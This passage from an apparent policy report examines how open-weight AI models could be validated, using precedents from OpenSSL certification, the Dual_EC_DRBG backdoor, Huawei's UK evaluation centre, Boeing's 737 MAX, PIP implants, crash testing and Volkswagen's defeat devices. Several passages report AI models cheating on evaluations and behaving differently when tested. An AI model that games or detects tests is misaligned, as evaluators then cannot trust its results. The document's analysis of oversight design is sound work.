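The certificate came with a document that gave a keyed hash of the source archive and the exact commands for building the program. Users had to check the archive against the hash, leave every file unchanged and run those commands on a suitable system. The build process stored a checksum in the finished program, and the module recalculated it at startup. If the values differed, the module would not run in its validated mode.

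The build instructions mattered because a compiler, the software that translates source code into a program, can produce different programs from the same code. With other settings, it might leave out a check that the laboratory had tested. Anyone could still edit OpenSSL or build it another way, but the validation did not cover the result.

A certificate for an open model could work in much the same way, with hashes of the weight files in place of the source archive and the setup for running the model in place of the build commands.

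This precision is expensive when many companies adapt the same software. NIST's November list had eight entries with "OpenSSL" in their names, from six companies, including Canonical, Oracle and SAP. Each was validated separately, even though the modules had a common origin. Thousands of altered AI models are in circulation, so a programme would have to test only the most widely used ones or leave the testing to the companies that deploy them.

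In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL's code for "heartbeat" messages, which help keep a connection open. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL failed to check the stated length. An attacker could send one byte, claim that it was about 64,000 bytes long and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, including passwords and private keys.

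The heartbeat code was outside the boundary of the validated module, so Heartbleed did not invalidate the certificate. The module still encrypted data correctly, but it shared the server's memory with the faulty code, so an attacker could steal the keys without breaking the encryption. A buyer who took the certificate to mean that all of OpenSSL was secure would have been mistaken.

The programme could have drawn a wider boundary around the library, but it would then have had to test more code and revalidate more updates. A validator of AI models can similarly choose to test the weights alone or the complete application. Either way, the certificate should state its boundary prominently, because few buyers will look for it in an appendix.

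### Dual_EC_DRBG

Testing a product against a standard gives little assurance if the standard itself is flawed. Cryptographic software uses random numbers to create keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can reconstruct the keys. In 2006, NIST published a standard with four approved random-number generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency.

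Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together, so a point can be multiplied by a whole number. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. In each round it does two things:

1. It calculates the point *sQ* and outputs most of the digits of its first coordinate.
2. It calculates the point *sP* and uses its first coordinate as the next secret number.

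In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed how this design could contain a backdoor. Suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, so an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities to recover *sQ*. Multiplying by *d* then gives

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

which reveals the next secret number and therefore every later output. Someone who doesn't know *d* can't feasibly calculate it from *P* and *Q*.

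Shumow and Ferguson could show that a backdoor was possible, but not that anyone knew *d*. In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden said that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. That month, NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and it later removed the generator from the standard. Nobody has published *d*, so the backdoor remains strongly suspected but unproven.

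Validation did not protect against this weakness and helped preserve it. The standard let users generate their own points, but a module had to use the published points to be certified. A laboratory checked that the module followed the standard, so a module could pass because it reproduced the suspect design exactly.

The tests also missed an ordinary bug. In December 2013, Steve Marquess, who managed OpenSSL's validations, announced that the Dual_EC_DRBG code in its validated module had passed the required tests even though it had never worked in practice. The fix was simple, but changing validated code would have required further approval, and the project chose to disable the generator instead.

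The case is a warning about relying on one government's AI tests, since a government may have an interest in leaving a weakness in place or may favour its own industry. Because the standard was published, outsiders were able to find the problem within about a year. Outsiders cannot check unpublished AI tests such as CAISI's PortBench in this way, but publishing the questions would let developers train on them. One compromise would be to let an independent group inspect the questions and scoring rules in confidence.

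The comparison with AI backdoors is limited because trained weights have no short, explicit description like the generator's design, which Shumow and Ferguson could analyze with only a few lines of algebra.

### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

Huawei's centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government, which wanted to manage the risks of using the company's equipment in telephone and internet networks. Huawei owns the centre and funds it through a budget agreed each year. Its staff, about 39 people at the end of 2019, need the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

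In June 2013, a parliamentary committee criticised this as a "self-policing arrangement", according to Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei’s cyber security unit, “the Cell”*. The committee wanted GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, to staff the centre with its own employees, or the government at least to strengthen its oversight. The UK government reviewed the centre in *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) and chose stronger oversight, setting up an Oversight Board in 2014.

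The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* describes the board's membership and rules. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chairs the board, and a Huawei executive is deputy chair. Other members come from Huawei, government departments and telephone companies. The board tries to reach consensus, but GCHQ can make the final decision if members disagree.

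The accountancy firm Ernst & Young audits the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year at the government's expense. The audit covers matters such as budgets, recruitment and reporting. The Oversight Board agreed that the audit would not assess the quality of the technical testing or whether the overall arrangement was appropriate. The NCSC reviews the technical work.

The audits found no major problem, but the centre still depended on Huawei. Its managing director needs a letter from the company granting authority over money and staff. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), that letter lapsed on 20 December 2020, and Huawei was late in replacing it. A contractual matter also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre tested that year. The board objected, saying that no contract or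 negotiation should unduly constrain that choice.

### Matching source code to the deployed product

The centre could read Huawei's source code, but network equipment runs binaries, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. If Huawei had built its products from different code, the inspection would have covered the wrong software. The centre therefore tried to build each product from the source code it could read and compare the result with the version Huawei shipped. It called a match "binary equivalence". The two versions did not have to be identical, because builds of the same code can differ in harmless details such as the time of compilation, but the centre had to be able to explain the differences.

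The first attempt, in 2011, failed. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) explained that staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British telephone companies had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to provide all the code, and appears to have done so from 2017. The centre then found that Huawei's own build process could not reliably produce the same program twice.

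| Year of work | Product evaluations | Matching source code to binaries | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | One of four pilot products could be built repeatedly | Only limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Checks on the other pilot products unfinished | Only limited assurance |
| 2019 | 42 | Centre verified eight builds | Only limited assurance |
| 2020 | 24 | Eight builds met the requirement | No overall improvement in software quality |

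Even the first success was of little use, because that version was incompatible with other software in British operators' networks and none of them could install it. The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2019 report traced the wider problem to build computers that still contained files from earlier builds, and to outdated tools that could produce different results from the same code. Huawei later simplified the process for some products, but in 2020 the board still described binary equivalence as a special project for Britain and doubted that Huawei would sustain it.

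The number of versions made the work harder. In 2019, four British operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station. Huawei said they all belonged to one global product line, but they differed so much that the centre had to examine the code each operator used separately. It also couldn't rely on work done in other countries, because it had no evidence that the products there were the same.

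Testers of open-weight models avoid this problem because they can download the same files that users run. Their equivalent difficulty is linking the weights to the training data and code. Gensyn made this possible for OPEN-1B by designing the whole training run for that purpose. Huawei's experience suggests that adding such a link later is slow even for ordinary software.

The board noted that linking Huawei's source code to the binary provides no assurance about the quality or security of either. Similarly, verifying an AI model's hash provides no assurance about the model's quality or security.

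### What the centre found in the code

By reading the code, the centre found faults that ordinary use would probably not reveal. In 2018, it examined two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, in four different versions. The newer one had six copies, but it still appeared to include code affected by ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

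Huawei required its programmers to use safe functions for copying data in memory, which check that the data will fit. On one circuit board that handled outside connections, about 11% of the direct calls to one family of copying functions used unsafe versions. The centre also found instructions that silently replaced a safe function with an unsafe one, so a programmer could appear to follow the rule while the finished software broke it. The oversight board said that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

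The centre's main advantage over someone testing an AI model was that its staff could compare a line of code with a written rule, show exactly where the code broke the rule and tell Huawei what to change.

The centre reported several hundred flaws and other issues to operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the increase to better testing and some especially poor components, not to a decline in Huawei's products. In AI validation too, a count of reported faults may reflect the testers' effort as much as the model's safety.

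Since 2012, the centre has reported its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw could affect national security, the centre may delay giving Huawei the full details so that the operators can protect themselves first, as it did once in 2019. A validator of open models could likewise warn large hosting companies first, but it would have no list of everyone else who had downloaded the weights.

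The arrangement led to some repairs. In 2019, the centre found a set of critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment. Huawei fixed them, but the fix added a command that could switch off other protections. During 2020, it fixed all the flaws that the centre reported. The NCSC had influence because Huawei wanted to keep selling and supporting its equipment in Britain. The developer of a free model, by contrast, may have no contract with its users and no financial reason to help them.

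### Claims about backdoors and the end of public reporting

In 2019 the NCSC said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects found so far in Huawei's equipment. It considered them the result of poor engineering, which many kinds of attacker could exploit. Huawei (2019) announced that the oversight report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors, but the reports did not claim this. Huawei had extended a judgement about known defects to all its code, including code in products the centre had never examined.

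An AI developer could easily make the same mistake, or mislead people deliberately, by advertising a model as having no backdoor when a government centre reported only that it found none. A validation contract should therefore specify the exact wording the developer may use in public and give the tester the right to correct misleading claims.

Detailed testing also didn't settle whether Britain should use Huawei's equipment. The US government restricted Huawei's access to American technology in 2019 and tightened the rules in 2020, which led the company to replace components. The NCSC concluded that the 2020 rule changes would affect its ability to provide enough assurance about some products and advised operators to stop buying them. In July 2020, the British government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. The evaluation centre continued to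 examine equipment already in use. It moved to a separate company, which Huawei still indirectly owned, so that the sanctions wouldn't affect its own supplies.

Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, citing the Telegraph, said that the government had published no annual report from the board since 2021 and that it was unclear whether the board still produced one. The earlier reports had been unusually frank, partly because the board wanted operators without a seat on it to understand the risks. Without new reports, those operators and other outsiders can no longer check whether Huawei kept its promise to make every product for Britain traceable to its source code.

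## Precedents in aviation, medical devices and cars

Governments require evidence that aircraft, medical implants and cars are safe, but they do only part of the testing themselves. In the US, aircraft manufacturers' own employees carry out much of the certification work. In the EU, manufacturers pay private companies to certify their medical implants. American car buyers can compare results from the government's crash tests with results from tests funded by insurers. Each of these arrangements has missed a serious danger.

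### Delegated certification at Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. For more than 50 years, it has delegated some of the checking to manufacturers' employees, who know the product well. Under a programme it set up in 2005, it authorises whole units within companies to do this work. Members of these units act for the FAA while the company pays their salaries.

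According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA is supposed to delegate low-risk, well-understood work and examine new or safety-critical designs itself. In 2013, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but they relied heavily on Boeing's documents, and reviewers outside Congress reached similar conclusions about the FAA's oversight.

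US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, while delegation was in place. But that safety record also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, so it doesn't show that delegation itself was safe.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and push it down again after the pilots corrected it.

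This happened more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 before it crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018. MCAS also responded to a false reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

### What the FAA didn't know about MCAS

Boeing had evidence of the danger almost six years before the first crash. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that at least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test. No rule required them to tell the agency, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had.

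Boeing also had financial reasons to make MCAS seem unimportant. If the FAA had required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model, Boeing would have had to discount each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and training. They planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and an employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

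In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

The FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS, but late in the process it delegated final approval to Boeing, according to a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general (Insurance Journal, 2020). FAA engineers examined MCAS in detail only after the Lion Air crash, when some of them first saw how the whole system worked.

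The FAA commissioned a review from JATR, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, which published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reported the panel's finding that the documents Boeing submitted had not evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (AIN, 2019) adds that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. The NTSB, which investigates accidents in the US, was also concerned that the pilots in both crashes had not reacted as Boeing's safety assessments assumed.

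There is strong evidence that Boeing's delegated staff were under pressure, but it is less clear how this affected MCAS. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The inspector general had also found undue pressure while the FAA was certifying the MAX, but Insurance Journal noted that none of those findings related directly to work on the MAX. There was a conflict of interest at GE too. An engineer told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to prepare GE's engines for tests and then conduct the same tests on the FAA's behalf.

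The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but the process was inadequate, partly because it included too little guidance on adding new technology to existing aircraft models. A validator of AI models could repeat this mistake by checking only that a developer had completed the required tests.

### The 2020 reform law

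Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law kept the delegation of certification to manufacturers but limited it for safety-critical systems, and it gave whistleblowers more protection (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026).

The FAA must now check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating approval of a critical design feature. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command and about failures they expect would be catastrophic. The law also gives the FAA a say in who joins a company's delegated unit. Under these rules, Boeing could no longer argue that it had no duty to disclose a danger like the one in the 2012 simulator test.

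Making the delegated staff independent has been harder. The law required an expert panel to review the arrangement, and the panel published its findings in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Boeing had reorganised its unit to protect members from interference and retaliation. But Boeing managers could still influence the members' salaries and furlough rankings, according to Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing’s Safety Culture* (2024).

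The FAA's own procedures have also been slow to change. Two months after the law passed, the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations were still open in June 2026. One was to update the rule on changes to existing aircraft, which had let Boeing certify the MAX as a version of a 1967 design.

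### Notified bodies and the PIP breast implants

In the EU, manufacturers can themselves declare that most low-risk medical devices meet the rules. For riskier devices, a private company called a notified body must review the design and check the manufacturer's evidence. National authorities appoint and supervise notified bodies, but manufacturers choose and pay them. Regulators can also spot-check products, order recalls and impose fines. Brundage and colleagues say these powers give the manufacturers' declarations force.

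Manufacturers who can choose their certifier can look for a lenient one. In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant with known dangerous features and found a Czech notified body willing to approve it.

The breast implant scandal at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, had a different cause. PIP sold implants that differed from the design its certifier had approved. The approved design used a medical-grade silicone gel, but from about 2001 PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone.

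PIP's notified body was the German company TÜV Rheinland. It had approved the design documents and the factory's quality system, so its certificate depended on PIP continuing to make the implants as the documents described. Between November 1998 and November 2006, TÜV visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from TÜV.

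French regulators discovered the unapproved gel in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. A British expert group concluded in 2012 that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other brands, but it did not find that the gel was toxic. In 2013, a French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud.

Like PIP, Boeing delivered products that differed from the approved design, although Boeing left a known fault unrepaired whereas PIP concealed a deliberate fraud. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that an alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but continued to deliver the aircraft, and an employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to postpone the repair until 2020.

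### The 2017 ruling and unannounced audits

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had inspected PIP's delivery notes and invoices. A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law required of a notified body.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the court ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that a notified body with evidence that a device might not meet the rules had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court also held that the certification system exists to protect patients, but that national law determines when a patient can claim damages from a certifier. In June 2017, Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim, but an appeal court in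 Paris found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent towards other women.

The ruling gave certifiers little reason to look for problems, since a certifier that examined only what the manufacturer showed it was unlikely to find evidence that would oblige it to investigate further. The EU was already changing the rules. In 2013, the European Commission had recommended unannounced audits at least every three years. A regulation that the EU adopted in April 2017, and applied from May 2021, made them compulsory at least every five years for the riskier devices. Auditors must test a sample of devices, or take a sample from the production line, to check that it matches the approved documents.

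PIP used the unapproved gel for about nine years, so the five-year minimum would have guaranteed only one or two surprise visits. Even one could have exposed the fraud if the auditors had tested the gel or checked whether PIP had bought enough of the approved gel to fill all its implants. Auditors who only repeated the usual review of paperwork might have missed it, even on a surprise visit.

### Crash tests and the untested side

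American car makers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then buys some cars and checks them. It also publishes crash ratings to help buyers choose between cars that meet the legal minimum.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) runs its own crash tests with money from car insurers. Insurers pay out less when people suffer fewer injuries, so they have a reason to want demanding tests. IIHS cannot keep a car off the market, but a bad rating can reduce sales.

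| Frontal test | Body that runs it | Share of the car's width that hits the barrier | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full width | NHTSA | 100% | 35 mph |
| Moderate overlap | IIHS | 40% | 40 mph |
| Small overlap | IIHS | 25% | 40 mph |

IIHS introduced the small-overlap test in 2012 because of its 2009 study of real crashes involving cars with good ratings for frontal protection. In that study, nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that seriously injured or killed people in the front seats involved only a small part of the car's front. When one corner of a car hits a tree, the impact can miss the main beams that absorb energy in a wider crash, and push the front wheel towards the driver's feet.

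The first 11 cars tested were mid-sized luxury models. Two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor. Manufacturers responded quickly. IIHS reported in 2016 that 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 models since testing began, and that nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating.

But IIHS had tested only the driver's side. In 2016, it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had all earned good ratings on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson performed well enough for a good rating on the passenger side. In the Toyota RAV4, the structure intruded 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's.

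IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to strengthen the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly, since every car on the road has a driver, and it did not accuse them of cheating. But buyers would reasonably have assumed that a good rating applied to both front seats. IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017 and made them a condition of its highest award for 2018 models.

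AI developers have the same incentive to improve whatever testers measure. If a validator tests refusals only in English, developers have less reason to make the model refuse the same requests in other languages. A validator should therefore keep some test variations unannounced and report their results separately.

### Volkswagen's test-recognition software

Regulators tested exhaust emissions in a laboratory by running each car on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that could detect these tests from measurements such as speed, air pressure, steering wheel position and how long the engine had been running.

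Researchers who later examined the code found that it compared the distance the car had covered since starting with the distance that official tests require at each moment. If the two matched closely enough, the software kept the pollution controls working properly. Otherwise, it reduced the controls, and the car emitted far more nitrogen oxides.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars. The engineers put portable equipment in the cars and drove them through cities and along motorways. They reported in May 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, so road driving alone could not explain the Volkswagens' results. Both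 Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests by California's regulator.

The road tests revealed a discrepancy but didn't show what had caused it. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a software update that it said would fix the problems. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that their emissions were still too high. The regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed software to defeat the tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

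The EU introduced compulsory road tests for new car models in September 2017. Traffic, hills and weather vary from one road test to the next, so a manufacturer can't program a car to recognise one fixed pattern of speeds. This variation also makes results harder to compare, so laboratory tests remain useful for measuring cars under equal conditions.

Testers of open models should also compare behaviour in different conditions, because AI models have cheated on evaluations. A tester can give a model the same job in an obvious test environment and in a realistic copy of a user's system, then look for differences. An AI model may behave differently under test without anyone having intended it, unlike the Volkswagen cars that were programmed to do so.

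### Applying the lessons to open models

These cases support paying testers with money that the developer doesn't control. PIP paid TÜV, and Boeing paid the staff who approved its designs, while insurers and a non-profit funded the tests that exposed the weaknesses in cars. But independent funding was not enough. The public laboratories that tested Volkswagen's cars did not depend on the company for income, and the cars still passed because the test conditions were predictable.

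A developer can also improperly influence an independent test after it has begun. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. A validation contract should therefore keep the developer's staff away from the test subjects and the scoring, and require the validator to publicly report any contact that occurs.

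Openness solves some of the problems that the FAA and TÜV faced. Testers can download an open model much as IIHS can buy a car from a dealer. Users can also check a model's hash to confirm that they have the version that was tested. Surgeons had no equally reliable way to check PIP's implants, which allowed the company to substitute a different gel. Surprise checks remain useful for hosted models.

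Evaluators can't learn from the weights what the developer already knows about the model. The developer may have a test result as alarming as Boeing's simulator result and never publish it. A partnership should ask developers for all their results on the risks it is assessing, especially the bad ones, and say in its report whether they agreed. CAISI, for example, had no contract requiring Z.ai to disclose its internal tests of GLM-5.2.

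Brundage and colleagues warn that an outside auditor without enough expertise can become a "rubber stamp". A validator with access to the weights still needs that expertise to decide which tests are relevant and to notice when a developer describes a new risk as an old one.

### Powers after approval

The comparison with aircraft, implants and cars is weakest in how authorities can respond after something goes wrong. In those sectors, they can act against a known manufacturer and trace many of its products, although these powers work imperfectly.

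| Product | What authorities can do after a failure | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Ground every aircraft of the type until the manufacturer fixes it | Regulators may act too late |
| Medical implants | Stop sales, withdraw approval and advise patients to have implants removed | Removal requires surgery |
| Cars | Order a recall, fine the manufacturer or refuse to approve its next model | Some owners never bring their cars in |
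| Open AI models | Warn users and, where the law allows, order hosts to stop serving the model | Private copies continue to work |

The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the Lion Air crash. In December 2018 it estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix it, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a solution. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the EU and Canada had already done so. The order was effective because airlines are easy to identify and cannot hide their aircraft.

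Recalling products from the public is harder. In December 2011, the French government advised about 30,000 women to have their PIP implants removed and offered to pay for the operations. Volkswagen's US settlement required it to buy back or modify at least 85% of the affected cars with two-litre engines by mid-2019, so some could stay on the road unchanged. Unlike owners of a faulty car or implant, people who have an open model can also make more copies of it.

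Regulators can also control changes to the product more easily in the other sectors. Boeing needs approval for a significant change to a certified aircraft. A driver can illegally remove a car's pollution controls, but this alters only that car, which an inspector can check later. An altered open model can spread to other users, and a regulator may not be able to find the person who altered it. The original developer is usually easy to identify but may have had no part in making a dangerous version.

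Regulators of aircraft and cars can also compare test results with accidents. Flight recorders helped investigators link the two MAX crashes to MCAS within months. IIHS found that drivers of cars rated good in its moderate-overlap test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Nobody has equivalent figures for open models, partly because nobody knows how often people use each one. A validator therefore can't tell whether models that do better on its safety tests cause less harm.

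An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft that it approved on incomplete evidence, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. A body that advises developers should therefore demand stronger evidence before recommending publication.

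## Choosing who tests, who pays and who publishes

At the end of 2026, someone who wants an open model validated can choose among four arrangements. A government institute can test it alone or with private partners, a private auditor can examine it, or an industry alliance can supply the tests. Testers can download the weights under all four, but the arrangements differ in what else testers can see, who pays them and who can stop them from publishing a bad result.

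| Arrangement | Access | Funding | Publication | Power to act | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute alone | Public weights; developer's records only if the developer agrees | Taxpayers | The government decides | None of its own; other agencies can use the results | The government may favour its own industry |
| Government institute with private partners | The same, plus the partner's experts and test questions | Each side usually covers its own costs | The agreement decides | The government decides what follows | The partner may also work for developers |
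| Accredited private auditor | Internal records and staff, under contract | Usually the developer | The contract decides | Can refuse or withdraw its approval | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| Industry alliance | Public weights and whatever members share | Member companies | Members decide | None over non-members | Members make, host or sell the models tested |

The other arrangements already exist, but the third is still mostly a proposal because nobody yet runs a general accreditation scheme for auditors of the most advanced models.

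### CAISSI and UK AISI

CAISI is part of NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer had put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, so the ratio is uncertain.

This budget limits the tests that CAISSI can run. Putting benchmark questions to a downloaded model is fairly cheap, but simulating an attacker who retrains the model is expensive. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI assumed that such an attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing. A $2 million test would use a fifth of CAISSI's annual budget but, by AP's ratio of the two budgets, only about 2.5% of UK AISI's.

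The American centre also lost two directors in 2026. In April, the White House realised that Collin Burns used to work for Anthropic and asked him to resign days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that his successor, Chris Fall, left after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. AP found that the centre still had no permanent head in November.

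Its public reports also stopped, though not all at once. In June, White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, according to unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They had also made it take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The centre still published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, along with a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 produced with UK AISI. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November AP found that the centre was no longer publishing its research.

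Both July reports assessed Chinese open-weight models and used American ones only for comparison. Two reports are too few to prove that this is a policy. But if a government publishes assessments of foreign models and withholds those of domestic ones, buyers can't tell whether a domestic model passed, failed or was never tested.

The White House has also taken more control of the centre's staff. In October, The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, under science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials later told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics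 feared the government might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

Nobody has produced evidence that the White House changed a CAISSI result, but outsiders would struggle to detect a change while the centre publishes nothing. It's also unclear who would decide to resume publication, because in October President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) describes the force's job as coordinating the federal government's dealings with AI companies and the public.

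UK AISI isn't independent of government either. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers control its budget and could restrict its publications. So far it has still published findings that embarrass major American developers, such as its July study of cheating by models from OpenAI and Anthropic. For now, a buyer is more likely to get a public assessment of a new open model from the UK government than from the US government. UK AISI mostly tests for dangerous abilities, though, so the buyer would still have to arrange reliability tests for its own use.

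### The agreements with Scale AI, OpenMined and the General Services Administration

CAISI's best-documented partnership is its cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. Under US law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a CRADA but can't give the partner money. The laboratory may also keep commercially sensitive results of the joint work confidential for up to five years. So a CRADA gives a government centre skills it lacks at little cost, but doesn't guarantee that the public will see the results.

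The partners announced the agreement in February 2025, and Scale published their first benchmark, DualChem, more than a year and a half later. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts selected 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and synthesising substances, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions have both harmless and harmful uses and don't state a malicious purpose, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

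Scale tested about 30 models. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error for that score is roughly four points either way, so a lead of two or three points could be due to chance.

Scale's more useful result is that the models' ratings of how dangerous each question was differed greatly from experts' ratings. Even when a model identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This agrees with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 would attempt cyberattacks when nobody mentioned a malicious purpose.

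Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team wanted to know how much a model could help a novice. DualChem measures this only partly, because it tests whether a model's answers are correct, and a novice may misunderstand a correct answer or lack the skill to act on it. To measure the help directly, researchers would have to give the same task to novices with and without the model and compare the results.

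Scale keeps the DualChem questions private so that developers can't train on them. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, told FedScoop that the government should analyse the results and make any policy decisions. That is a sensible division of work, but Scale has commercial ties to the industry it tests. It sells training data to AI developers. In 2025, Meta, which has released several open-weight models, bought 49% of the company. Scale's contract with the government should therefore let CAISI staff inspect the questions and rerun a sample of the tests, especially those on Meta's models.

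Scale published DualChem when CAISSI had stopped publishing its own assessments. Giving a private partner its own right to publish makes it harder for a change in government policy to keep results from the public, an advantage the partnership's designers may not have intended.

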